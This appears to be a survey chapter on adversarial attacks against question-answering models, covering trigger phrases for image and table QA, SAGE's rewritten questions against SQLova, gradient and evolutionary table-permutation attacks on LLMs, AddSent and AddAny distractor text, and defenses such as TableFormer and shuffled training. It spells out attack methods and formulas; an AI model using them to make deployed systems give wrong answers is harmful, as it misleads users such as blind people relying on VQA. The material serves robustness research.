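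Chokshi (2026), in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, chose more carefully which words to drop in a program that shortens prompts to save money. The program deletes stop words but always keeps question words and negations such as "not" and "never", because losing one could change the meaning completely.

### Replacing the subject

To test for overstability, Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of each question to the image network with a noun that consistently had a low attribution. For example, "What is the man doing?" became "What is the tweet doing?" They repeated this with ten nouns, including "childhood", "copyrights" and "jumper". On average, 75.6% of the questions that the network had answered correctly got the same answer as before.

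A network that used the subject properly would surely have changed more of its answers. But the test is harsh. "What is the tweet doing?" has no right answer for most photographs, and the network still has to pick one of its 3,000 answers. A person who had to answer might well assume a typing error and describe what the man was doing. The test also used the nouns that the network was most likely to ignore.

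An example from their talk is more convincing. When they asked how *asymmetrical* the white bricks were, the network answered "very", as it had for "symmetrical". Both questions make sense, but "very" can't be the right answer to both.

### Questions from blind users

Paid workers wrote the questions in the tests above. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (Halbe, 2020) applied the phrase attack to VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people and the questions they asked about them. These questions are conversational, so an extra phrase is less out of place. Many can't be answered, often because the photograph doesn't show what the person needs, and the correct response to those is "unanswerable".

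VizWiz is fairly small, so Halbe calculated attributions on a larger set of ordinary image questions, using a separate model. Words such as "what", "many", "is", "this" and "how" had consistently high scores. Halbe built phrases from them and tried these on two other models. One was Pythia, which had won the 2018 VizWiz challenge. These are some of its results with the phrase before the question:

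| Question | Share answered "unanswerable" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 58% | 53% |
| guide me on this | 74.28% | 47.8% |
| answer this for me | 82.66% | 46.27% |
| in not a lot of words | 85.15% | 44.66% |
| in not many words | 91.3% | 42.29% |
| in not many words, what is the answer to | 97.06% | 38.16% |

Pythia scored 35.43% with an empty question, only slightly below its score with the longest phrase. In most cases, the attack made the model reply "unanswerable". This is safer for a blind user than a confident mistake, but a system that gives that reply to nearly every question is of little use. Some failures were wrong answers instead. Adding "in not many words" before a question about the colour of a fruit changed one model's answer from "yellow" to "1", and Halbe's attributions traced the new answer to the word "many".

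The other model had the same design as the image network of 2018, but Halbe trained it on VizWiz. The strongest phrase cut its accuracy from 48.8% to 38.44%, almost exactly its score on empty questions. Its accuracy fell more when phrases came at the end of the question, whereas Pythia's fell more when they came at the start.

Halbe's study has no control phrases made of low-attribution words, so we can't separate the effect of the triggers from the effect of a longer question. "Answer this for me" was a control in 2018, but Halbe uses it as an attack, and it considerably reduces performance.

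Halbe also replaced words in the questions with low-attribution words that changed the meaning. The model then usually answered "unanswerable", which Halbe takes as a sign that it doesn't rely too much on the image. Mudrakarta's team saw the opposite when they replaced subjects. The likely reason for the difference is that VizWiz contains many unanswerable questions, so a model trained on it can reject a question that makes no sense. But the model already answered "unanswerable" to more than half of the unchanged questions, which makes Halbe's result less impressive.

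### Writing adversarial questions automatically

Phrases written by hand are easy to recognise and filter out. In *Generating Semantically Valid Adversarial Questions for TableQA*, Zhu, Zhou and Xia (2020) instead trained a network, SAGE, to rewrite the whole question. They attacked SQLova, a model that uses BERT to translate questions about tables into SQL, the standard language for database queries. SQLova was trained on WikiSQL, a dataset of 80,654 questions on 24,241 Wikipedia tables. Unlike WikiTableQuestions, WikiSQL includes the correct query for every question. For example, the query for "What is the bronze value associated with ranks over 5?" is "SELECT Bronze WHERE Rank > 5".

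The queries also provide a clear test of whether a rewritten question keeps the original's meaning. The rewrite is valid if a person would translate both questions into the same query.

SAGE starts from the correct query and writes a new question for it. Placeholders stand in for names and values such as "1999", so that SAGE is less likely to lose them. Its training combines three aims:

1. Write a question like the one a person wrote for this query, which keeps the language fluent.
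2. Stay close to the meaning of that question, according to an automatic similarity score.
3. Lower the probability that SQLova gives to each correct part of the query.

Training minimises the sum

L = L(fluency) + 0.8 × L(similarity) + 0.1 × L(attack)

where L(attack) = −Σ log(1 − p), and p is SQLova's probability for each correct part. This term is close to 0 when SQLova thinks the correct parts unlikely, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. The attack is white-box, because SAGE learns from SQLova's gradients. Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step that would normally block the gradient, so Zhu and colleagues use a smooth approximation of the choice to pass it back.

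They compared SAGE with simpler attacks that replace one word in the original question. Three native speakers judged the validity of a sample of 100 questions from each method and ranked another sample for fluency. Lower fluency scores are better, and the original questions scored 2.2.

| Method | SQLova's query becomes wrong | Valid questions | Fluency rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one word with any other | 49.46% | 20.3% | 4.39 |
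| Replace one word with a similar one | 23.80% | 64.0% | 3.39 |
| SAGE without the third aim | 7.76% | 90.3% | 2.61 |
| SAGE | 17.61% | 78.7% | 2.71 |

The first method breaks SQLova most often, but four fifths of the questions it produces no longer mean the same as the originals, so SQLova's changed queries may be correct. Adding the third aim to SAGE more than doubled its success, but made about one question in eight invalid when it would otherwise have been valid. There is a trade-off between fooling the model and keeping the meaning, even when training includes a term for each.

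Zhu and colleagues' figures don't quite establish their conclusion that SAGE produces the most genuine adversarial questions, meaning questions that are both valid and successful. Multiplying the validity and success rates gives 13.9% for SAGE and 15.2% for replacement with a similar word. Both numbers are probably too high, because a question whose meaning has changed is more likely to get a different query, and this would affect the replacement method more. To settle which method produces more genuine adversarial questions, people would have to judge the validity of the successful attacks separately.

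It can be hard to tell which words cause an error. For example, SAGE rewrote "What is the sum of wins after 1999?" as "How many wins have a year later than 1999?", and SQLova counted the entries instead of adding up the wins. "Later than" is a more likely cause than "how many", even though "how many" is more obviously linked to counting. SQLova wrote the correct query for "How many wins in the years after 1999?" but made the same mistake with "What is the sum of wins in the year later than 1999?"

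Zhu and colleagues then retrained a smaller version of SQLova with about 56,000 of SAGE's questions added to its training data. This mainly made the model more resistant to the kind of attack it had been trained on. SAGE's success rate fell from 16.55% to 10.30%, while the success rate of similar-word replacement fell only from 27.36% to 25.29%. Answer accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 84.5% to 85.5%.

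### Would anyone ask these questions?

Mudrakarta and colleagues admit that their attacks "may seem unrealistic". They checked by hand that their phrases were free of content, but they report no test with outside readers like the one for SAGE. Adding "in not a lot of words" doesn't change what is being asked of a model that can only return a cell or a number. A language model can write at any length, so the same phrase is a request for a short answer, and a different response might be correct. A phrase such as "one way or another" could also seem to be part of the question when it comes at the end.

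Few people would begin a question with "in not a lot of words", but they do write similar phrases. Chokshi describes polite and hedging phrases as pervasive in conversational prompts, including "if it is not too much trouble", which contains "not", the trigger word that hurt Neural Programmer's performance so much.

Sometimes an ordinary rewording changes a model's answer. When Mudrakarta and colleagues asked "Which country won the most medals?", Neural Programmer selected the largest total and answered "Cuba". When they asked which country won "the most number of medals", it selected the largest number of bronze medals and answered "Argentina". The second wording is a little clumsy, but many people would use it.

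Paraphrases are a more natural test, although someone still has to check that they keep the meaning. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a language model to rewrite each benchmark question five times, with instructions to preserve the meaning and avoid negations. Avoiding negations removes one common source of error, but it also excludes paraphrases that use "not".

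Polite phrases have only small effects on more recent models. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) put polite or rude openings before 50 multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4o. Accuracy was 80.8% with very polite openings, 82.2% with none and 84.8% with very rude ones. They found these differences statistically significant over ten runs, but every run used the same 50 questions, and the gap between "very polite" and "none" is less than one question.

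Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, repeated the test with 1,446 questions in six subjects on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Adding a very polite opening changed accuracy by between −2.14 and +1.47 percentage points. Only one of the 18 differences was statistically significant, about as many as we would expect by chance.

Harmless phrases affect these models far less than the image network, which lost 11 points to "answer this for me". But neither study chose its phrases by looking for words the models rely on, so the polite openings resemble the 2018 control phrases more than the attacks. Both studies also report average accuracy, in which a question that a phrase fixes can offset one that it breaks, whereas union accuracy would count the broken one as wrong.

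## Changing the table: reordered rows and columns

An attacker can also rearrange the table without changing the question. The order of rows and columns usually doesn't affect the correct answer, so a person would give the same answer as before, but a model that relies on the layout may give a different one.

### A program that needs a sorted table

Neural Programmer answered "which nation earned the most gold medals?" with the program "reset, prev, first, print", which drops the bottom row and returns the nation in the top one. Here is what happens on a made-up medal table in two different orders:

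| | Sorted by gold medals | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Norway (9) | Canada (4) |
| Row 2 | Japan (6) | Norway (9) |
| Row 3 | Canada (4) | Italy (1) |
| Row 4 | Italy (1) | Japan (6) |
| Answer from "reset, prev, first, print" | Norway | Canada |
| Answer from the row with the most gold medals | Norway | Norway |

Norway is at the top in six of the 24 possible orders, so the program is right a quarter of the time. With ten nations, it would be right a tenth of the time. An attacker could break it without knowing anything about the model, since sorting the table by name would usually be enough.

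To measure how much Neural Programmer depended on accidents like this, Mudrakarta and colleagues ran the trained model on altered versions of the validation tables. Its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%.

They call this a row reordering attack, but the altered tables differ from the originals in more than row order. The tables come from a method by Pasupat and Liang that draws new values for each column separately, which breaks up the rows, but keeps sorted columns sorted. A medal table sorted by gold would probably still be sorted by gold, so a program that picks the top row would still find the country with the most golds. The drop to 23% shows that many of the model's programs fitted only the original table, but we can't tell how many of them relied on row order.

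### Why invented tables work better than shuffled ones

Pasupat and Liang had good reason not to simply shuffle the rows, because they wanted to expose spurious programs, which reach the right answer by the wrong steps, and many of these don't depend on row order. In the example of the athlete's last first-place finish, the spurious program that looks for the longest time returns the right answer, Thailand, in any row order. A correct program that takes the first-place row nearest the bottom of the table would often fail after shuffling, because it needs the rows to be in date order. Shuffling would therefore have eliminated the correct program instead of the spurious one.

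Their method changes the contents instead:

1. Draw new cells for each column from the values already in it. Sorted columns stay sorted, and anything the question mentions, such as "1st", must still appear.
2. Make 30 invented tables this way, and run every program that gave the right answer on the original table.
3. Group together the programs that agree on all 30 tables. There were 1,237 groups for an average question.
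4. Choose five tables that separate the groups well, and pay online workers to answer the question on each.
5. Discard the groups that disagree with the workers.

These are the answers of three programs for the athlete's results:

| Program | Original table | Invented table A | Invented table B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last first-place row | Thailand | China | Finland |
| First-place row with the longest time | Thailand | Germany | China |
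| Year before the one in the bottom row | Thailand | China | China |

Table B happens to be enough to single out the correct program, but nobody knows this before the workers have answered. If they had answered "China" on table B, two programs would have been left. Pasupat and Liang therefore choose the tables that leave the least uncertainty on average, which means minimising

Σ nₜ log nₜ

where each nₜ is the number of groups that share one particular set of answers. Table B alone leaves a pair and a single group, so the sum is 2 log 2 + 1 log 1, or about 1.39. Tables A and B together separate all three, and the sum is 0.

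When answers were calculated from hand-written correct programs, the five carefully chosen tables narrowed the candidates to a single group for 32.7% of questions, compared with 22.6% for five random tables. Real workers made mistakes, and some invented tables made no sense, such as those in which someone died before being born. For 11.3% of the questions, the workers' answers ruled out every program. The 92.1% figure for spurious programs removed excludes these questions. Keeping programs that disagreed with the workers on only one table reduced these failures to 3%, but also reduced the share of spurious programs removed to 78%.

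### Removing spurious programs from the training data

A parser in this field is a model that translates a question into a program. In 2017, Krishnamurthy, Dasigi and Gardner published one that reached 43.3% accuracy on WikiTableQuestions, compared with 34.8% for the best earlier single model. They trained it on questions paired with programs that gave the right answer, and they credited the improvement to the network's design.

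In *It was the training data pruning too!*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) found another cause. They expected the parser to produce many spurious programs, because its published training procedure did nothing to remove them, but it produced few. Pasupat then told them that the downloadable training data had already gone through the filter with invented tables. When they retrained the parser on unfiltered programs, its accuracy was only 36.3%.

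The filter added seven percentage points, while the unfiltered parser was only 1.5 points ahead of the earlier model. The new design may still have mattered substantially, because the earlier model might not have gained as much from filtered data, and Mudrakarta's team stress that the design was essential too. They kept all the training settings the same, although they doubt that adjusting them would have closed the gap.

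Both accuracies are for ordinary tables. A parser that learns from fewer spurious programs should also cope better with a reordered table, but this experiment didn't test that. The filter also needs a list of candidate programs, which Neural Programmer doesn't have. For such models, the same paper suggests adding the invented tables and their answers to the training data.

### Teaching a model which cells to use

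Cho, Amplayo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial TableQA*, tackled the same problem by recording which cells a correct calculation uses for each training question. If the answer is 14 because three cells contain 5, 2 and 7, the model learns the location of those cells as well as the total. Marking the cells is much easier than writing a program, since anyone who understands the question can do it.

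Their model, Neural Operator, is penalised in training for choosing the wrong cells as well as for giving the wrong answer. They tested it on baseball statistics, with questions based on 21 templates from baseball experts. Sempre, in the table below, is Pasupat and Liang's more traditional system.

| Model | Chose exactly the right cells | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Programmer | 22.9% | 32.4% |
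| Sempre | 58.4% | 64.4% |
| Neural Operator, trained without marked cells | 34.8% | 54.6% |
| Neural Operator, trained with marked cells | 72.3% | 80.3% |

The difference between the two columns is the minimum share of questions that a model got right from the wrong cells. For Neural Operator, marking cells reduced this difference from 19.8 points, more than a third of its right answers, to 8 points, or a tenth of them. This is a big improvement, but Sempre's difference was about as small without marked cells.

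Many answers in Cho and colleagues' data were 0, which made lucky guesses easy, so they made zeros rarer by changing table values that didn't affect the answer. Neural Programmer's accuracy fell from 32.4% to 31.2% and Neural Operator's from 80.3% to 80.1%. The drops were small because the change affected only 12% of the test set. If accuracy on the rest stayed the same, Neural Programmer lost about ten points on the altered questions and Neural Operator less than two. In a second test they changed the operation a question asked for, such as from a maximum to a sum, and the drops were again small. Neither test reordered rows or columns, so we don't know whether marked cells help when the order changes.

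### Searching for the worst order

Language models read a table as text, so reordering its rows or columns changes their input. *The Power of Order* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Adversarial Table Permutation, an attack that uses a model's gradients to search for an order that makes the model fail.

The header has to stay on top, but the other rows and all the columns can go in any order. A table with ten rows below the header and five columns has 10! × 5! possible orders, about 435 million, so trying them all is impractical. Dong and colleagues first removed questions that depend on the order, such as those about the "first" or "top" row. These made up 3.0% of their questions from WikiTableQuestions.

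The attack tries to make the correct answer as unlikely as possible. It maximises

L = −Σ log p(aₜ)

where p(aₜ) is the probability that the model gives to the t-th token of the correct answer after seeing the reordered table, the question and the earlier tokens of the answer.

We can write a reordering as a permutation matrix, a grid with a single 1 in each row and column and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the table by one such matrix reorders its rows, and multiplying by another reorders its columns. But a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and one order can't change gradually into another. The attack therefore uses "soft" permutation matrices, whose entries can be any numbers from 0 to 1 as long as each row and column adds up to 1.

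To get a soft matrix, the attack starts with a grid of adjustable numbers and takes their exponentials, which makes them all positive. It then divides each row by its sum, divides each column by its sum, and repeats. This is called Sinkhorn normalisation. For a table with two rows, it could go like this:

| Stage | First row of the matrix | Second row of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 1 | 1, 1 |
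| Divide each row by its sum | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Divide each column by its sum | 0.62, 0.29 | 0.38, 0.71 |
| After many repetitions | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67 |

The first position in the table now holds an average of the first two rows' word embeddings, weighted two thirds to the first row and one third to the second. No real table contains such a blend, so an attack that works on blends may fail on every real ordering of the rows.

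To prevent this, the attack subtracts a penalty based on entropy, which measures how evenly the matrix D spreads its weight:

H(D) = −Σ Dᵢⱼ log Dᵢⱼ

The entropy is 0 for a real reordering, about 1.27 for the final matrix above, and about 1.39 when all four entries are 0.5. The attack maximises L − 10 H(Dᵣ) − 10 H(D꜀), where Dᵣ and D꜀ are the soft matrices for the rows and columns. The entropy penalty helps a little. On one dataset, the attack lowered a model's score from 0.30 to 0.18 without the penalty and to 0.14 with it.

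The last step turns each soft matrix into a real ordering by choosing the ordering whose entries in the matrix have the largest sum. In the example, keeping the original order gives 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.33 and swapping the rows gives only 0.67, so the rows stay where they are. A standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best ordering without trying them all. The attack also does this in every round of the search, because a model's input includes position numbers, which can't be blended. Its 20 rounds take about ten seconds per question on one high-end graphics processor.

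This is a white-box attack that requires the correct answer. A variant that only pushes the model away from its original response was almost as effective.

### How much does the search add?

Dong and colleagues tested ten open models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. These are some of the scores on WikiTableQuestions, where lower scores mean a more successful attack:

| Model | Original table | One random shuffle | Worst of 20 shuffles | Gradient attack |
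|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| TableLLM-8B | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Most of the damage usually comes from shuffling alone. Qwen2.5-14B lost 0.21 under the attack, but it had already lost 0.14 after one random shuffle. The gradient search caused a drop only 0.04 larger than the worst of 20 shuffles did. The search mattered more for Qwen2.5-7B, where a single shuffle caused less than half of the total drop. TableLLM-8B was also vulnerable, even though it was trained specifically to answer questions about tables.

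Column order matters more than row order. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.38 when the attack could only move rows, which is better than its score after one random shuffle of both rows and columns. It scored 0.36 when the attack could only move columns. This is likely because the text lists the table row by row, so moving a column changes every line, while moving a row leaves the text within it unchanged.

Gemini 2.5, a language model from Google, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the correct answer, without seeing the table. On 500 examples, its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with human ratings, so they are a reasonable measure, but a score of 0.47 doesn't mean that 47% of the answers were right.

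A lower score also doesn't always mean that the model used the wrong part of the table. In one example, the question was which sports competition had the largest average attendance. With the original table, Llama correctly named the State of Origin rugby series. With the reordered table, it began copying out the rows, garbled several names and numbers, and ended by saying that the maximum was "62". The series' average was 62,202, so the model had apparently found the right row but never named the competition.

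Dong and colleagues interpret this example differently. They found that attention to the cell with the correct competition fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level, and concluded that the new order misdirected the model's search for evidence. They may be partly right, but their conclusion rests on one example, and the response suggests that the model went wrong while writing it.

### Larger models

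The gradient attack needs access to a model's internals, so it doesn't work on closed models, but anyone can shuffle the tables given to these models. Dong and colleagues shuffled tables for Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o. They also ran an evolutionary search, using 30 queries per question. The search keeps the most harmful row and column orders, combines and varies them, and tests the results.

| WikiTableQuestions | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o |
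|---|---|---|
| Original table | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Rows reversed | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Columns reversed | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| One random shuffle | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Worst of 20 shuffles | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Evolutionary search | 0.60 | 0.63 |

These models did much better than the small ones on the original tables, but a single shuffle lowered their scores just as much, by 0.20 and 0.17. The weakness is therefore not limited to models that do poorly on the original tables.

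The exact numbers call for caution, because Gemini 2.5 judged its own responses as well as GPT-4o's, and 0.95 is surprisingly high. *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of only 68.14% on WikiTableQuestions for GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model than GPT-4o. Gemini may have scored too leniently, or the questions may have been easier. But it scored the original and shuffled tables in the same way, so leniency alone wouldn't produce the drop.

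Xing, He and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence in *MMTU*, a benchmark of 28,136 questions covering 25 kinds of work with tables, from answering questions to finding errors and writing database queries. They shuffled the tables for GPT-5, the chat version of GPT-5, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. GPT-5 and R1 write out their reasoning before they answer. All four models did worse with shuffled rows, worse still with shuffled columns, and worst with both, even though the three left-most columns, which often contain names or other identifiers, always stayed in place.

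Some of this decline may not be a fault, because some of the 25 tasks involve the position of a row or column, so order matters more to them than to a question about medals. But the result agrees with Dong and colleagues' finding that columns matter more than rows, and it was obtained with different models and without a language model as the judge.

Another test by Xing and colleagues suggests why columns are harder. They asked GPT-4o to find a single fact in tables of different shapes. It was right 81% of the time with 50 rows and 5 columns, but only 43% of the time with 5 rows and 50 columns. To match a value with its header in a wide table, the model has to track the value's position across a long line of text, and it can easily be off by one column.

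GPT-5 is the newest model in any of these experiments, so they leave open how much order affects the models released since.

### Designs that ignore the order

The most thorough remedy is to build a model that can't detect the order of rows and columns. *TableFormer* (Yang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) does this by modifying TAPAS, a BERT-based model that answers questions by selecting cells. TAPAS receives each token's row number, column number and position in the text. In one example, it was asked for the longest song in a table that listed two, with lengths of 5:02 and 5:00. It answered 5:00, but gave the right answer when the first row was moved to the bottom. Yang and colleagues suspect that TAPAS had learned from its training data to favour lengths near the end of a table.

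TableFormer removes the row and column numbers and restarts the count of positions in every cell. This would normally leave the model unable to tell which cells belong together, so it receives that information in another way. When the model calculates how much attention token i should pay to token j, it adds a learned number that depends only on how the two are related:

score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + b(relation of i and j)

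The first term compares the two tokens in the usual way, where q and k are lists of d numbers calculated from the tokens. There are 13 relations, including "same row", "same column" and "from a cell to its column header". Two cells in the same row stay in the same row after a shuffle, so the scores and the answer don't change. The "same row" relation is by far the most important. Without it, accuracy on a validation set fell from 62.1% to 32.1%.

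Yang and colleagues compared the models on sequences of simple questions derived from WikiTableQuestions. TAPAS scored 61.1% on the original tables and 57.4% on shuffled ones, while TableFormer scored 66.7% on both. The small drop for TAPAS understates how often shuffling affected its answers. Shuffling changed whether its answer was right for 14.0% of the questions, which means about 9% went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. For TableFormer, the figure was 0.2%, and those cases came from tables with duplicate columns.

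TableFormer takes about 20% longer to train, and it can't answer questions like "which one is at the top of the table?" Yang and colleagues consider the second limitation unimportant because they found only four such questions among 1,800. But they looked only at the 125 questions that a TAPAS model had answered correctly and TableFormer had not, so they probably missed some. The 3.0% that Dong and colleagues removed from WikiTableQuestions is probably closer to the true share for that dataset.

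Doing the same is harder for a language model that has already learned to read text in order. Li and colleagues add a separate network, TaMo, that treats each row and column as an unordered set of cells. It condenses the table's structure into extra input that the language model receives before the text. TaMo raised the score of Llama 2, an older open model, from 29.86% to 37.06% on WikiTableQuestions without further training of the language model itself. When the language model was also trained, the gain was smaller, from 43.28% to 45.81%.

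TaMo doesn't guarantee the same answer for every order, because the language model still also receives the table as text. But Li and colleagues found that TaMo made answers more consistent on shuffled tables. Without it, most of the models they tested gave consistent answers to fewer than 40% of questions, with GPT-4 as the exception. Their test is an odd choice for this purpose, because three of its five question types identify a row by its number. If those numbers only give the row's position, shuffling the rows changes the right answer.

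### Training on shuffled tables

A simpler remedy is to keep the model as it is and show it tables in many different orders during training. Yang and colleagues tried this with TAPAS, using between one and 16 shuffled versions of each table:

| Training | Accuracy, original tables | Accuracy, shuffled tables | Answers that became right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS, no shuffled versions | 61.1% | 57.4% | 14.0% |
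| TAPAS, 1 version | 63.4% | 63.4% | 9.9% |
| TAPAS, 4 versions | 65.1% | 65.0% | 8.1% |
| TAPAS, 16 versions | 62.4% | 62.2% | 7.0% |

A single shuffled version was enough to close the accuracy gap between original and shuffled tables, and it also improved accuracy on the original ones. But about one answer in ten still changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right when the table was shuffled, which average accuracy doesn't show. An attacker who can try several orders needs only one that produces a wrong answer. Even with 16 shuffled versions, half of the original instability remained.

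Dong and colleagues propose going further by training on the worst orders their attack can find. They also suggest a defence based on randomised smoothing, which makes a model more stable by combining its outputs over many random variations of the input, but they tested neither idea. Training on the worst orders would be slow, at ten seconds per example. Since a random shuffle causes much of the damage, ordinary shuffled training may well provide most of the benefit.

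### Answering by running code

A model can also write a program that a computer runs on the table. A database query for the nation with the most gold medals compares all the values, so it returns the same nation however the table is ordered, unless there is a tie. Xing and colleagues attribute the lead of reasoning models on their benchmark partly to strong coding skills. GPT-5 scored 69.6% on it, and its chat version scored 57.7%.

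Running a program doesn't make an answer independent of row order if the program itself relies on that order. Neural Programmer ran a program for every question, and the instruction to take the top row was executed correctly. A language model that reads the whole table before writing code could make the same mistake, taking the top row because the nation with the most medals is listed there. Showing the model only the column names would prevent this, but the order of the columns could still affect its code. The model would also no longer see how the cells are written, which it often needs to write working code.

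Code has the advantage of being easy to check, because anyone can run the same program on a few shuffled copies of the table and see whether the answer changes. Pasupat and Liang had to pay people to answer each question again because their invented tables had different contents, but shuffling doesn't change the right answer unless the question is about order. The check would catch the program that takes the top row of the medal table, but not the one that finds the athlete's last win by looking for the longest time, since that program gives the same answer in every order.

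## Adding text to a passage, by rule and by gradient search

When a question is about a passage, an attacker can add text to the passage without changing the rest. The sentence with the answer is still there, so a careful reader should find it. But the model now has to rule out the added text as an answer.

### Turning the question into a distraction

The best-known attack of this kind is AddSent, by Jia and Liang. It uses the question to write a sentence that looks like an answer but is about something else:

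1. Change what the question asks. Replace nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and replace names and numbers with words that people use in similar ways. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Each of 26 types has one fixed fake answer, which in this case is "Central Park".
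3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 handwritten rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Pay five online workers to correct the sentence separately, and three more to throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

The attack appends each surviving version to the passage in turn and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer. A simpler variant, AddOneSent, picks a surviving version at random without querying the model.

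For the question about the quarterback who was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, the added sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The man, the number and the game are all different, but BiDAF, a 2016 network that predicts where in the passage the answer starts and ends, changed its answer from "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean".

### How much the added sentences hurt

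Jia and Liang measured the damage with F1, a score that gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the recorded one. Precision (P) is the share of the model's words that are in the recorded answer, and recall (R) is the share of the recorded answer's words that the model gave. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the recorded answer is "Denver Broncos" and the model answers "Broncos", precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so F1 is 1 / 1.5, or about 67%. "Jeff Dean" shares no words with "John Elway", so it scores 0. A model's overall score is its average F1 over all the questions.

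On 1,000 SQuAD questions, AddSent lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4% to 36.4%. AddOneSent lowered it to 46.6%, so about three quarters of the drop required no access to the model. Jia and Liang looked more closely at four of the models, two versions each of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, a similar network. When AddSent made one of these models miss a question it had previously answered correctly, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

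People scored 92.6% on the original passages, 79.5% with AddSent and 89.2% with AddOneSent. AddSent counts the worst result from up to five versions of each passage, so the extra tries alone lower the score, as with union accuracy. Jia and Liang also checked 100 of the attacks that had fooled BiDAF and found only one added sentence that could count as an answer to the question, because AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". The drop in the models' scores therefore mostly reflects real errors.

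Some of the models' mistakes were crude. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption".

### Searching for words that make no sense

AddAny, Jia and Liang's second attack, adds ten words that don't have to form a sentence. It starts with ten random common words and improves them one position at a time. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, and keeps the one that most reduces the model's expected F1:

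expected F1 = Σ p(a) × F1(a)

The sum runs over all possible answers a, and p(a) is the model's probability for each. Suppose the right answer is "Prague", and the model gives it a probability of 0.60 and gives "Chicago" 0.40. The expected F1 is 0.60. If a new word changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, the model still answers "Prague", but the expected F1 falls to 0.55. An attacker who sees the probabilities can therefore tell that the word helped, while one who sees only the answers cannot.

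The search ends as soon as the model's answer has an F1 of 0, or after six passes through the ten positions. Each pass takes about 300 queries for a ten-word question. If three passes aren't enough, the attack starts four more searches alongside the first, so it can need thousands of queries for one question.

These are the average scores of the four models:

| Attack | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| none | 75.7% |
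| AddSent | 31.3% |
| AddAny | 6.7% |
| AddAny with common words only | 46.1% |

AddAny finds gibberish strings that contain many words from the question. Including these words clearly makes the attack much stronger. But strings of common words alone still lower the models' scores by almost 30 points, which is hard to explain by a resemblance to the question.

Jia and Liang describe their attacks as tests of overstability, because the models fail to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only looks similar. This description fits AddSent well but AddAny less well, because AddAny's gibberish doesn't change the meaning of the passage, and a model that changes its answer anyway is oversensitive.

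### Why training on the examples helped so little

An obvious defence is to include such sentences in the training data. Jia and Liang did this with BiDAF, using the first three steps of AddSent to write a sentence for every training example. The model's F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, and its score on ordinary passages hardly changed.

They then tested the retrained model on a slightly altered attack, AddSentMod, which puts the sentence at the start of the passage and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The model scored only 39.2%, compared with 34.3% without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a short list of fake answers.

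Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation on a stronger model derived from BiDAF. They compared AddSent with AddSentDiverse, their own version for training, which puts the sentence at a random position and draws the fake answer from all the real SQuAD answers of the right type. In both cases a fifth of the training examples had an added sentence. The table shows F1 in percent:

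| Training data | Ordinary passages | Sentence at the end (AddSent) | Sentence at the start | Random position | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| with AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| with AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Position was the more important shortcut. For the model trained with AddSent, moving the added sentence from the end to the start lowered its score by almost 28 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by only five more. When the sentence was at a random position, 77% of this model's errors were answers from the added sentence, so the model had not learned to recognize that the sentence was about something else.

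AddSentDiverse removed both shortcuts, and the model did about equally well on all four tests. Wang and Bansal also gave the model information about synonyms and opposites in the question and passage. This raised its score under AddSent to 78.91% and brought its score on ordinary passages back to 84.49%. Nearly two thirds of its remaining errors under AddSent were on questions it also got wrong without the added sentence.

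This is a good result, but all four tests use sentences built in nearly the same way. Wang and Bansal hoped their method would work against other kinds of added text, but they didn't test it on AddAny, for example.

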